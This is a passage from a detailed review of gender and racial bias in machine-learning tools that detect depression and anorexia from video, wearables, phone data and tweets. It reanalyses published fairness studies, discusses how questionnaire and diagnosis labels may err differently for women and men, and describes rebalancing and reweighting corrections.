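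The test set has about 54 people, and labelling them all as not depressed would be correct for two-thirds of them. The best model classified about eight more people correctly than that, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 69% to 90%. It was also the best of 15 combinations on the same test set, and the median combination scored 67%, no better than labelling everyone as not depressed.

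To compare women and men, Estevez and colleagues divide a model's error rate by the error rate of a rule that always gives the more common answer. A value of 1 means the model is no better than that rule, and the best model's overall value was 0.53. A model that never flagged men would get a value of 1 for them, however high its plain accuracy. The measure counts missed cases and false alarms equally, so women and men could have the same value but very different miss rates. Estevez and colleagues recommend giving missed cases more weight before anyone uses such a model in a clinic.

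## Experiments on video diaries, phone data and social media posts

In the US interviews, models mostly missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. In video diaries, movement data, phone records and tweets, the direction of the gap varies by dataset, and sometimes models make one kind of error more often for women and another more often for men.

### Video diaries

Cheong and colleagues trained models on D-Vlog, Depresjon and Psykose and then tried three standard corrections on each. For D-Vlog, they used the network Yoon and colleagues had built for it, which combines measurements of the face and voice, and averaged the results of three training runs. The network classified about 64% of the videos correctly, compared with about 58% if every speaker were labeled depressed.

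The network did slightly better on men than on women, although D-Vlog has half as many videos from men. Its sensitivity and accuracy were both 1.09 times as high for men as for women, and it flagged men 0.92 times as often. These three ratios are inside the 0.8-to-1.2 range. The fourth, for equalised odds, was 1.84, which Cheong and colleagues read as strong bias in favor of men.

Women got more false alarms than men, although that last figure would mean the reverse, by a wide margin, if it were men's false-alarm rate divided by women's, as in Cheong and colleagues' formula. Depression is equally common among the women and men in D-Vlog, so a network that flagged more of the depressed men and more of the other men would flag more men overall, and this one flagged fewer. The ratio also fell to 1.42 when they changed the rule to flag more borderline men, although extra flags can only raise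 men's false-alarm rate. They probably divided the other way round, or compared the people correctly cleared. If the test videos have the same mix as the whole set, sensitivity was about 73% for men and 67% for women, and the false-alarm rate was roughly 30% to 40% for men and 45% for women.

Women therefore did worse on both kinds of error, which points to a weaker signal in their videos and not to unequal depression rates.

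Cheong and colleagues suspect that cutting videos at 596 seconds contributed to the gender gap, because it removed the ending from more of the women's videos than of the men's. To check whether the women's videos were harder to classify, they measured how uncertain the network was about its predictions. Because there were twice as many examples from women, they expected the network to be clearly more certain about women, but its uncertainty was almost the same (0.649 for women and 0.645 for men). They did not retrain the network on longer inputs, so the effect of cutting remains untested. It may be small, because the share of videos that were cut differed by only 11 percentage points between women and men.

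The padding of short videos could matter as much, since it reveals their length to the network. In the averages that Yoon and colleagues published, length differs more between depressed men and other men (584 seconds against about 437) than between depressed women and other women (about 667 against 588). If the network also recognizes gender, it could do better on men because of video length rather than how depression looks or sounds. Giving the network the same few minutes of every video would test this.

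Chance is a third explanation. If the test set held a fifth of the videos, about 36 would come from depressed men and 75 from depressed women, so a 6-point gap in sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

Other evidence on video is scarce. *Context Matters* (2026), which compares methods of detecting depression from video, identifies only one earlier fairness study that used video alone.

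### Rebalancing toward men and toward women

Cheong and colleagues tried to correct the D-Vlog network in three ways. They blended pairs of existing examples into artificial new ones, made errors on one gender count for more in training, or left the network unchanged and flagged everyone of one gender whose score was borderline (40% to 60%). They applied each correction once in favor of men, the smaller group, and once in favor of women.

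| Correction | Gender favored | Accuracy | Men's sensitivity ÷ women's | Men's accuracy ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Artificial examples | men | 66% | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Artificial examples | women | 65% | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Reweighted errors | men | 65% | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Reweighted errors | women | 65% | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Borderline cases flagged | men | 64% | 1.38 | 1.14 |
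| Borderline cases flagged | women | 64% | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Every correction moved both ratios further from 1. Cheong and colleagues conclude that a correction can worsen bias if it does not address the cause.

The first two corrections had nearly the same effect whether they favored men or women. If the ratio of women to men in the data were the problem, favoring men and favoring women should have moved the sensitivity ratio in opposite directions. This result agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the ratio of women to men hardly matters by itself.

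In the last row, the ratio rose to 1.16. It should have fallen below 1.09, because flagging more women can't lower the sensitivity for women. Perhaps the network was trained again from scratch for that row. If so, results can vary about as much between training runs as between corrections, and the table is only weak evidence about whether the corrections helped or did harm.

### Wrist sensors

Cheong and colleagues trained a very small neural network on Depresjon, leaving out one person at a time for testing. The network flagged men 0.93 times as often as women, and its sensitivity for men was 0.82 times that for women. Two measures, accuracy (0.72) and equalised odds (0.47), fell outside the accepted range. Cheong and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can be biased even when the samples are balanced.

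The samples were balanced by number of men and women, but the men had a higher depression rate, which directly affects the accuracy ratio. A model that flagged nobody would be right on 48% of the men's days and 66% of the women's, a ratio of 0.74, which is close to the reported 0.72.

The sensitivity ratio is a fairer test, but it comes from 10 depressed women and 13 depressed men. Recognizing seven of the women and seven or eight of the men would give a ratio of about 0.82. The network also missed a larger share of the men, whereas the one-cue calculation predicts that a model with gender information would miss more of the women. The network flagged women and men about equally often even though the men were depressed 1.5 times as often, so it probably could not infer gender from movement.

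Artificial examples raised accuracy on Depresjon from 72% to 77% and brought three of the four measures into the accepted range. They also changed the sensitivity ratio from 0.82 to 1.20, so the network went from missing more men to missing more women. Different results for three or four patients would be enough to cause that change.

Cheong and colleagues did not have the gender of the controls in Psykose, the schizophrenia dataset. They could therefore compare how often the network recognized female and male patients (a ratio of 0.92), but not how often it wrongly flagged healthy women and men. Among patients alone, the share flagged, the sensitivity and the accuracy are the same number, but the paper reports ratios of 0.92 for the first two and 0.94 for accuracy, and the difference grows after some of the corrections. The paper's finding that Psykose shows no algorithmic bias is based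 on three women with schizophrenia and does not cover false alarms.

### A gap of 16 points in phone records

Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, report one of the largest gaps in favor of men. They used ten weeks of call records from 55 people, 21 women and 34 men. The label was whether a person scored in the upper or lower half of the group on a short scale of general mental health, not whether they had depression.

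Park and colleagues tried five kinds of model, and the best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 78.6% of people correctly, with 87.2% correct for men (about 30 of 34) and 71.3% for women (about 15 of 21). Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.16, and a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 percentage points in women's favor to 38 in men's. Park and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but they got it by comparing 100 reruns on the same 55 people.

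They also write that all five models did worse for women, but their neural network was right about 62% of the women and 59% of the men. Their table gives it a 12-point gap because they averaged the size of the gap in each run, regardless of which gender did better.

The disparate-impact ratio of 0.68 that Cho quotes is the share of women whom the model placed in the healthier half divided by the share of men. Together with the reported difference of 26 points, it implies shares of about 56% for women and 82% for men.

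These figures suggest that the men were about 2.5 times as likely as the women to be in the healthier half, because the model recognized people with good mental health about equally well in both genders. Suppose 69% of the men and 27% of the women were in that half, and the model recognized all of these people and missed 40% of the rest, regardless of gender. It would then be right about 88% of the men and 71% of the women, almost exactly as reported. The gap in accuracy could therefore come entirely from the difference in mental health between the men and women in the sample.

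Park and colleagues found a 33-point gap in the false positive rate, which does not fit this reconstruction. In their study, "positive" means good mental health, so a false positive is a person in poor mental health whom the model classified as healthy. They do not say which gender had the higher rate. If they subtracted in the same order as for accuracy, the model missed men at a higher rate. With 55 people and these figures, the study can't settle which gender the model misses more often, although it is usually read as showing that such tools fail women.

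Park and colleagues then applied a correction called a disparate impact remover. It replaces a raw value, such as the number of calls, with one based on the person's rank among people of the same gender. A woman who makes more calls than 80% of women is then treated like a man who makes more calls than 80% of men. The gap in accuracy shrank to 1.7 points, and overall accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 77.1%. The gap narrowed mostly because accuracy for men dropped to 78.5%, while accuracy for women rose to 76.8%. The model classified about three fewer men and one more woman correctly.

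### Larger phone studies

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, studied a far larger sample of 650 people across the United States, 482 of them women. An app recorded location and phone use for 16 weeks, and participants repeatedly filled in the PHQ-8. Because the researchers deliberately recruited people with symptoms, 46% of the scores were at or above the cut-off of 10.

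The best model had an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. Among men alone, its AUC was 0.52. Adler and colleagues also compared people across genders, because a model can rank people well within each gender and still score one gender too high. The model ranked depressed men above women without depression 52% of the time.

According to the paper's discussion, the model gave depressed men a lower risk than healthier women. But a figure of 52% means the two groups were practically level, which is still bad for a screening tool. The average penalty for being a depressed man was small, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

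Other divisions mattered more than gender. The model ranked depressed people with jobs above people without jobs who were not depressed only 43% of the time. A group's size appeared unrelated to how well the model ranked its members, so underrepresentation is an unlikely cause. Adler and colleagues argue that the same behavior relates to depression differently in different groups. More phone use in the morning was associated with a lower risk of depression at ages 18 to 25 but a higher risk at 65 to 74. This is the same problem as in the earlier two-sign example, with age in place of gender.

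The intervals in the paper are narrow (0.49 to 0.55 for men) because they only reflect variation across 100 reshuffles of the same people. With 168 men, a more realistic interval is about 0.43 to 0.61. The study is large enough to show that the tool hardly works, but not that it works worse for men. Adler and colleagues also used each person's first PHQ-8 result as the prediction for every later one. This gave an AUC above 0.80, much better than the predictions from weeks of phone data.

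Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024), in *Illuminating the Unseen*, tested eight published algorithms on phone and wristband data collected between 2018 and 2021 from about 500 students at one US institution. Six of the eight had a balanced accuracy between 50% and 61%. Zhang and colleagues report that no algorithm was consistently fair, and that there were disparities by gender, race, sexual orientation, immigration status and being the first in the family to attend college.

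Their main table does not give the size or direction of any gap. It is described as a list of adjusted p-values, but every entry is 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05, which are the cut-offs that the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests assigns to five ranked results. The table therefore seems to show the order of the p-values, not their values.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave an algorithm each student's first-generation status, and a disparity in its miss rate for first-generation students disappeared. In the 2021 data, however, gender gaps in accuracy and false alarms became significant. Developers who correct for one characteristic therefore need to check the others again.

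Most phone studies can't examine gender. Zhang and colleagues cite a review that found only 5% of sensing studies from 2018 to 2022 looked at harms to particular groups. Small samples are still a limit in 2026. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* states that its student sample is too small for separate models by gender. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* compares demographic groups within a sample of 95 adults, far too few to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity.

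### Depression on Twitter

Social media studies have larger samples but weaker labels. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) used two sets of Twitter users. CLPsych has 475 people who had written that they had been diagnosed with depression and 475 controls. Multitask, which includes part of CLPsych, has 1,400 people in each group. Nobody confirmed the diagnoses, and some controls may be depressed.

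The data did not include users' stated gender or race, so Aguirre and colleagues inferred both from the words in the tweets. Their gender classifier was right 83% of the time, and they kept only users for whom the classifiers were at least 95% confident. Women were overrepresented by this method, but men were overrepresented when they inferred gender from names instead, for the 622 CLPsych users whose names they could recover.

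They trained a simple classifier on word counts and other features of the text and calculated F1 for four groups.

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Women of color | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Men of color | 0.76 | 0.45 |

White women and white men had almost the same results, as the one-cue calculation predicts when depression rates are equal. The controls in CLPsych match the depressed users in age and gender, which makes the rates equal for women and men, but they do not match them in race. Women of color did worst in one dataset and best in the other, where men of color did worst. Analyzing the results by gender alone would have missed both failures, and analyzing them by race alone would have made them harder to see.

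The two low scores may partly reflect chance, because some of the groups are very small (the CLPsych training data has no Hispanic men). They may also partly reflect the share of depressed people in each group, which affects F1 and may differ between the four. But when Aguirre and colleagues trained on equal numbers from each group, errors were still more common for people of color, so a lack of examples does not fully explain the gap.

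Depression may also show differently in their tweets. Earlier research found that depressed users say "I" and "we" more often. In CLPsych this held for white users but not for people of color, and in Multitask it did not hold for men of color. Women generally used these words more than men, whether or not they were depressed, so a model that relies on these words could wrongly flag women as depressed.

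Balancing Multitask evenly across the four groups improved the fairness scores, mainly by making the classifier worse. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.48 for men of color but fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for white women, from 0.83 to 0.68 for white men and from 0.91 to 0.82 for women of color. Matching the groups to national depression rates instead raised F1 for men of color to about 0.55 and lowered it less for the other groups.

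### Anorexia on Twitter

Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) used similar methods to study anorexia in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*. Their data came from 503 Spanish-speaking Twitter users. Clinicians read the tweets and judged that 177 of the users, 127 women and 50 men, showed signs of anorexia. That is 45% of the women and 23% of the men, so a model that used gender should flag women more readily and miss a smaller share of their cases.

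The paper reports the opposite, but gives three different figures for the gap. The main text reports that most models missed women about twice as often as men. The abstract gives miss rates of 8.2% for women and 0.5% for men, a ratio of 16. A results table for one logistic regression model gives 13.6% and 1.2%, a ratio of 11. Cho's 2026 review says the rate for women was "many times higher", which fits the abstract and the table but not the main text.

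The 13.6% and 1.2% listed in the table as miss rates are probably false-alarm rates, because the software seems to have treated "no anorexia" as the positive class. For men, the table lists an accuracy of 94.8%, a miss rate of 1.2% and an F1 of 0.968, but that accuracy and miss rate would give an F1 of about 0.90 for detecting anorexia. With "no anorexia" as the positive class, all the F1 scores in the table, for both genders and every correction, come out right to within 0.003.

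The accuracies then give miss rates of about 29% for women and 19% for men. Women were still missed about 1.6 times as often, which is close to the doubling in the text. These rates correspond to 37 of 127 women and 9 of 50 men, and the gap could be due to chance. The gap in false alarms, about 21 of 157 healthy women and 2 of 169 healthy men, is much less likely to be due to chance.

This reading also fits the explanation from Solans Noguero and colleagues, who suggest that women talk about food and dieting more than men do, whether or not they have an eating disorder. The tweets of women with and without anorexia would then look more alike, and a model would make more errors of both kinds for women.

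Reweighting the training examples, the most successful correction, cut the listed rate for women from 13.6% to 11.1% and raised the rate for men from 1.2% to 4.0%. If these are false-alarm rates, reweighting also raised the miss rate for women from 29% to 32% and lowered it for men from 19% to 16%, so a correction that appeared to help women would have left more of them undetected. Another method, calibrated equalised odds, changed nothing.

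Cheong and colleagues recommend training a separate model for each gender when there is enough data. When Solans Noguero and colleagues did this, the gap between women and men grew, by up to 500% for one neural network. Results for women were better when the training data included men, even though most of the positive cases were women.

Like the models, four of the five clinicians matched the group's final labels better for men than for women, and pairs of clinicians agreed with each other slightly less often about women. The labels for women may therefore contain more errors, which would lower a model's measured performance for women even if it classified both genders' tweets equally well.

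### Which gender did worse

The table compares these studies with three of the interview studies. "Worse off" refers to missed cases unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Data | Make-up | Worse off | Depressed people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | US interviews, sound | 39% of women and 22% of men depressed in training | Men (F1 0.58, women 0.64) | 14 |
| Junias and colleagues | US interviews, text | 27% of women and 19% of men depressed | Men | 42 |
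| Bauer and colleagues | German clinic interviews | 31% of women's and 27% of men's recordings | Men slightly; women on false alarms | about 150 recordings |
| Cheong and colleagues | D-Vlog videos | Twice as many women, equal depression rates | Women, on both errors | not stated (555 depressed videos in the whole set) |
| Cheong and colleagues | Depresjon, movement | 34% of women's and 52% of men's days | Men slightly | 23 |
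| Cheong and colleagues | Psykose, movement | 3 women among the patients | No clear gap; false alarms unknown | 22 (schizophrenia) |
| Park and colleagues | Call records | 21 women, 34 men | Unclear; accuracy lower for women | about 27 (lower half on a mental health scale) |
| Adler and colleagues | Phone sensors | 482 women, 168 men | Men slightly | about 1,800 samples from 650 people |
| Zhang and colleagues | Phones and wristbands | About 500 students | Direction not given | not stated |
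| Aguirre and colleagues | Twitter, CLPsych | Half of users depressed, more women | Women of color (F1) | up to 475 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Twitter, Multitask | Half of users depressed, more women | Men of color (F1) | up to 1,400 |
| Solans Noguero and colleagues | Twitter, anorexia | 45% of women and 23% of men ill | Women, on both errors | 177 (anorexia) |

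## Whether depression labels mean the same for women and men

Every error rate in that table is accurate only if the labels are right. If a questionnaire or a clinician misses depression more often in men than in women, the comparison between the two groups is wrong for any model.

The argument that depression labels miss some men starts from the claim that many depressed men show their depression through anger, drinking or risk-taking. The questionnaires ask mainly about sadness and loss of interest, so some of these men would score below the cut-off and be labelled "not depressed". A model trained on those labels would learn to classify similar men as healthy. Because the test labels come from the same questionnaire, the test would count these errors as correct answers. The argument is coherent, but some of its steps have much better evidence than others.

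### Anger, drinking and risk-taking

Psychologists call low mood, guilt and loss of interest *internalizing* symptoms, and anger, heavy drinking and recklessness *externalizing* ones. Earlier studies summarized in *The prevalence and risk of developing major depression* found more low mood, fatigue, and sleep and appetite problems in depressed women, and more substance abuse, risk-taking and poor impulse control in depressed men. *Further Validation Study of the Gender-Specific Binary Depression Screening Version (GIDS-15)* reports that the latest revision of the US diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, added a passage on such differences.

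In 2013, Martin, Neighbors and Griffith tested whether widening the list of depression symptoms changes the gender gap. University of Michigan-Dearborn's *Study finds men as likely as women to be depressed* reports that 26.3% of men and 21.9% of women met the criteria for depression on a scale that included male-type symptoms. On a scale that combined these with the traditional symptoms, the figures were 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women, a difference too small to count as a gap.

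The additional men were not necessarily depressed. *Gender-biased diagnosis and treatment of depression* (Walther, 2025) notes that men are more than twice as likely as women to have a substance use disorder. Any scale that awards points for drinking will therefore find more men, whether or not depression is the reason they drink. Both scales also classed more than a fifth of people as depressed, which suggests a loose definition.

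A more direct test is to compare men and women whom clinicians have diagnosed with depression. *Masculine depression and acute mental health burden* (2026) used the Male Depression Risk Scale, a questionnaire about anger, aggression, substance use, risk-taking, bodily symptoms and suppressed emotion. The depressed men scored no higher than the depressed women. But these patients had been diagnosed in the usual way, so the sample probably left out men whose depression shows only as anger.

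There is some evidence that the male scale detects problems that the PHQ-9 misses. *Gender-Sensitive Depression Scales* (2026) describes a study of men with mental health difficulties in which scores on the male scale, but not on the PHQ-9, distinguished the men in treatment from the others. Being in treatment is a poor measure of depression, though, since a man may be in treatment for his drinking or his temper.

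Men probably show more externalizing symptoms than women, but men's and women's symptoms overlap heavily. Screening for a wider list of symptoms would identify more depressed women as well as more depressed men.

### What the questionnaires ask

Only two of the nine PHQ-9 questions are about low mood and loss of interest. The others cover sleep, tiredness, appetite, low self-worth, concentration, slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. A man who denies low mood and loss of interest can still reach the cut-off of 10 by answering "more than half the days" to five of the other questions. *Bidimensional structure and measurement equivalence of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* reports that both women and men in three German population samples scored highest on sleep problems, followed by fatigue.

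The PHQ-9 does not cover anger, drinking or risk-taking, but the claim that questionnaires focus mainly on sadness is wrong in its case.

Clinical interviews are stricter than questionnaires because the manual requires at least five of the nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or loss of interest. A man who admits to neither of those two can still score as depressed on a questionnaire, but not in an interview. Replacing questionnaires with interviews is usually good advice, but it would still miss men like him.

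### Whether equal scores mean equal illness

Statisticians check a questionnaire for *measurement invariance*, which in its stronger forms means that a man and a woman with the same underlying severity are expected to give the same answers. If men tended to understate low mood, for instance, they would score lower on that question than equally ill women, and the check could detect the difference.

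The PHQ-9 usually passes tests of measurement invariance by sex. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found invariance by sex in Peru and cites similar results from US students and Spanish primary care patients. *Factor structure, measurement invariance, and concurrent validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* also found it among Norwegian psychiatric outpatients, though the women still scored higher than the men.

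There are exceptions. The Peruvian paper mentions a Dutch study of patients at high risk of depression, in which the overall score was more closely tied to sleep problems in women and to loss of interest in men. This does not fit well with the idea that loss of interest is a female symptom. Among South African students, *Sex Differences in Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* found a group of women with high depression and mainly bodily symptoms, but no matching group of men.

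Tests of measurement invariance cover only the questions on the form, so a questionnaire can pass even if it omits the symptom that matters most for some men.

The other kind of check compares the questionnaire with a diagnostic interview. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, 4,541 of whom had major depression. Against the interviews closest to clinical practice, a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 85%. Sensitivity was not associated with sex. Specificity was a median of 3 percentage points higher for men, so the PHQ-9 wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of women without depression than of men without it.

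The cut-off with the best combined sensitivity and specificity was 9 for men and 11 for women. The gain over using 10 for everyone was only 1 or 2 percentage points, and Negeri and colleagues advise against separate cut-offs. The type of interview mattered far more. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was only 64% when measured against fully structured interviews, which lay interviewers read out without using clinical judgment.

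This is strong evidence that the PHQ-9 matches an interview diagnosis about equally well for women and men. It cannot show whether the diagnosis itself is right for men, because the interview uses the same nine symptoms. Both would miss a man whose depression takes another form, and his result would count as agreement between them.

### Why the recorded rates differ

The simplest reply to the argument is that women really are depressed more often. In nationally representative surveys from around the world, women's odds of major depression are 1.95 times men's. At that ratio, if 10% of women were depressed, 5.4% of men would be. Most of these surveys used structured interviews, so doctors' assumptions about women are unlikely to explain the difference.

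The pattern by age also suggests a real difference. Girls and boys aged 8 to 11 report almost the same level of symptoms. The gap opens at about 12, is widest in the mid-teens and then shrinks to a stable level in adulthood. If men's reluctance to admit sadness were the only cause, that reluctance would have to change with age in the same way. It might partly do so, since boys learn what others expect of men during those years, but real causes that begin around puberty seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Because the surveys all use the standard symptom list, they can't show how many depressed men it misses.

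Clinicians' records raise the opposite worry, that doctors diagnose women too readily. Bacigalupe, Martín and colleagues (2024), in *Is the diagnosis and treatment of depression gender-biased?*, compared two diagnoses for 2,941 people aged 60 and over in one district of Stockholm. The first came from five years of records in the national register of hospital and specialist care. For the second, study physicians interviewed each person about their symptoms, and researchers who did not know the person's sex applied the diagnostic criteria.

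| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed according to the register | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| Depressed according to the study | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Of those depressed in the study, no register diagnosis | 65% (32 of 49) | 56% (54 of 96) |
| Of those not depressed in the study, register diagnosis | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| Of those depressed in the study, taking antidepressants | 16% | 34% |
| Of those not depressed in the study, taking antidepressants | 4.8% | 8.4% |

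After adjustment for age, women were 63% more likely than men to have a register diagnosis, but only 6% more likely to have a study diagnosis. When Bacigalupe and colleagues also adjusted for current symptoms and use of health services, women were still 44% more likely to have a register diagnosis. The researchers conclude that doctors may be over-diagnosing women and, less certainly, under-diagnosing men. The 9-point gap in missed diagnoses could easily be chance, because there were only 49 depressed men.

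The study's finding of equal rates is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 6% difference ranges from women being 25% less likely to be depressed than men to 50% more likely, so women could still have a moderately higher rate. The physicians who asked about symptoms also knew each person's sex, which could have biased their assessments. And because the register went back five years, a woman who had recovered from depression would appear over-diagnosed. Bacigalupe and colleagues respond that there is no clear evidence that recovery rates differ between women and men.

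The bias also seems to depend on occupational class. In the non-manual class, women were 65% more likely than men to have a register diagnosis after the same adjustments. Among former manual workers, women were 17% less likely, although the interval is wide enough to allow a difference in either direction.

Walther, replying to the Swedish study, puts more weight on the men whom doctors miss. He attributes low rates in men to their avoidance of help and to symptoms that do not match the criteria. Avoiding doctors keeps a man out of training data drawn from medical records, but it does not affect his label in a study where everyone fills in the same questionnaire. Only symptoms that do not match the criteria, or a reluctance to report symptoms, would affect that label.

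Men die by suicide three to four times as often as women, which is the most serious reason to suspect that men's depression goes unseen. *Validation of a gender-specific binary depression screening version (GIDS-15)* (2025) describes a program on the Swedish island of Gotland in the early 1980s that trained doctors to recognize and treat depression. Suicides then fell significantly among women but hardly changed among men. The doctors may have learned to recognize only the usual symptoms, or the men at risk may never have gone to a doctor. Suicide deaths are an uncertain measure of depression, though, because whether an attempt is fatal depends heavily on the method used.

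### How wrong labels distort a comparison

Suppose the questionnaire marks as depressed 70 of every 100 truly depressed men and 90 of every 100 such women. Suppose also that a model trained on its results flags 80% of the people it marked and 20% of those it did not.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly depressed | 100 | 100 |
| Marked by the questionnaire | 70 | 90 |
| Marked, and flagged by the model | 56 | 72 |
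| Not marked, but flagged by the model | 6 | 2 |
| **Reported sensitivity** | 80% | 80% |
| **True sensitivity** | 62% | 74% |

The model's measured sensitivity is equal for women and men, but it actually misses 38 of the 100 depressed men and 26 of the 100 depressed women. If it flags 20% of the people the questionnaire did not mark, whether or not they are depressed, its reported false-alarm rates are also equal, and it satisfies equalised odds.

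In general, if the questionnaire marks a share q of depressed people, and the model flags a share a of those marked and a share b of the rest:

true sensitivity = q × a + (1 − q) × b

When a and b are the same for both genders, the hidden gap is the difference in q multiplied by (a − b), here 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points. A model that matched the questionnaire's labels perfectly would have a = 100% and b = 0%, so it would get a perfect test score but have a hidden gap of the full 20 points. Developers who improve a model's score against a faulty label can therefore make the model less fair.

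The result depends heavily on b. If depressed men sound depressed even when they deny it on a form, the model might flag 60% of the men the questionnaire missed. With the same b for women, true sensitivity would be 74% for men and 78% for women. The therapists who sided with the voice model over the PHQ-8 in the insurance calls offer slight support for this possibility.

If a model detected hidden depression in men, those detections would be counted as extra false alarms. On the DAIC-WOZ transcripts, GPT-4o-mini, given one labeled example, had a false-alarm rate of 36% for men and 23% for women. But hidden depression is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the model flagged hidden cases as often as labeled ones and otherwise made the same errors for men as for women, about 15 of the 60 men labeled "not depressed" would have to be depressed to produce this gap. The PHQ-8 would then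 have missed 15 of 34 depressed men, a far higher share than in the worked example.

Wrong labels can also make a gap between women and men appear where none exists. Negeri and colleagues note that the PHQ-8 performs almost identically to the PHQ-9, so suppose it has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity for everyone in the DAIC-WOZ training set. The PHQ-8 labels 14 of the 63 men and 17 of the 44 women as depressed. At those rates, only about 6 of the 14 men would have major depression according to an interview, compared with about 13 of the 17 women. A "depressed" label is less often correct for men because a smaller share of men are depressed, which leaves a larger share who can be wrongly labeled as depressed.

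A model that is equally good for women and men, finding 77% of the truly depressed and flagging 23% of the others, would have a measured sensitivity of about 44% for men and 63% for women when tested against these labels. This could explain some of the apparent disadvantage to men in the interview experiments. The size of the effect is uncertain because the calculation treats the interview as the truth and uses accuracy figures from mostly medical settings. The effect does, however, run in the opposite direction from the usual argument about hidden male depression.

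### What rebalancing leaves in place

Suppose a dataset has 250 men and 250 women, and 100 of each are truly depressed. The earlier questionnaire, which marks 70 of 100 depressed men and 90 of 100 depressed women, would give a depression rate of 28% for men and 36% for women. A model that can infer gender would learn from these labels to flag women more readily, although the true rates are equal.

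Rebalancing removes that false difference. A developer might keep 70 people from each of the four groups, so that half of each gender is labeled depressed. But about 12 of the 70 men labeled healthy would still be depressed, compared with about 4 of the 70 women labeled healthy. Copying or blending examples of depressed men does not help, because those examples all come from men whose depression the questionnaire recognized. Recruiting more men would add wrong labels at the same rate.

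In the medical-image experiment by Jones and Glocker, wrong labels in one group did little harm when the model could not distinguish the groups. A speech model can probably distinguish women from men, so it has less of this protection. Jones and Glocker could also test on clean labels, which depression researchers do not have.

Without accurate labels, a real improvement can look like a new bias. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold for men until the model flags 92% of marked men and 32% of the others. True sensitivity for men rises to 74%, the same as for women. An auditor using the questionnaire would measure a sensitivity of 92% for men and 80% for women, find more false alarms among men, and might recommend undoing the change.

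### Choosing a label

Each common source of labels selects people in its own way.

| Label | Who counts as depressed | Likely error for men | Likely error for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | People who report enough of the listed symptoms | Misses men who deny symptoms or have unlisted ones | Marks slightly more women without major depression |
| Diagnosis in records | People who saw a doctor and got a diagnosis | Misses men who avoid doctors | May include women whom doctors diagnosed too readily |
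| Self-description online | People who write that they have a diagnosis | Misses undiagnosed men and men who keep quiet | Includes any over-diagnosis, among women willing to post |
| Screening result predicted from records | People whom a model expects to score high | Misses the men the questionnaire misses, and perhaps those with thin files | May overrate women with long files |

Diagnoses in records are attractive as labels because hospitals already hold them for many thousands of people. But in the Swedish cohort, only 17 of the 65 men and 42 of the 179 women with a register diagnosis were depressed when examined. Some of the others had probably recovered. If a developer used five years of records to label current depression, most of the positive labels would be wrong, and nearly three times as many would belong to women as to men.

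In the Twitter data used by Aguirre and colleagues, the depressed men are those who had a diagnosis and chose to announce it. A classifier might work well on them and still fail on men who tell nobody. Testing on this data would not reveal it, because those men are either absent or among the controls. Matching the controls by gender does not change who is in the depressed group.

*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of label can matter. Earlier models of depression around childbirth used diagnosis codes and prescriptions as labels, and predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women. Wong and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, a problem like that of a care algorithm that used health costs to measure illness. They instead predicted questionnaire results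 from the records of 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that screens everyone after a birth.

With that label, the gap reversed. The models flagged patients from racial and ethnic minorities about 24 points more often than non-Hispanic White patients and missed them 18 points less often. Minority patients screened positive more often, so some of the difference in flags was warranted. With AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64, the models were too weak for their predictions to serve as labels for people who never filled in a questionnaire.

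All the patients were female, so the study cannot show how changing the label would affect men. The same reasoning favors questionnaires that everyone completes over records of who received care, since questionnaires would at least include men who avoid doctors. Wong and colleagues add that under-reporting on a questionnaire is easier to adjust for than missing diagnoses, because researchers can lower the cut-off. A lower cut-off would help with men who understate their symptoms, but researchers would have to add questions for men whose symptoms are not on the form.

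## Rebalancing, reweighting and separate thresholds

Developers rarely know which labels are wrong, so the usual corrections treat the labels as correct. They change the mix of training examples, limit what the model can learn about gender, or change the score at which a person is flagged. Each helps with some kinds of imbalance but not others, and several can close a gender gap by finding fewer depressed people.

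### Dropping and weighting examples

The simplest correction is to drop recordings, as Bailey and Plumbley did when they kept 14 from each combination of gender and label in the DAIC-WOZ training set. That balances the classes, the genders and the depression rates, but it discards 51 of the 107 recordings. A developer who worries only about the difference in depression rates between genders can leave out 27 of the 49 men without depression, which makes 39% of each gender depressed and keeps 80 recordings.

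Weighting has a similar effect and discards nothing. During training, the error on each example counts for more or less depending on its group. In *reweighing*, one of the methods that Dang and colleagues tested, the weight is

w = (n_gender × n_label) / (n × n_group)

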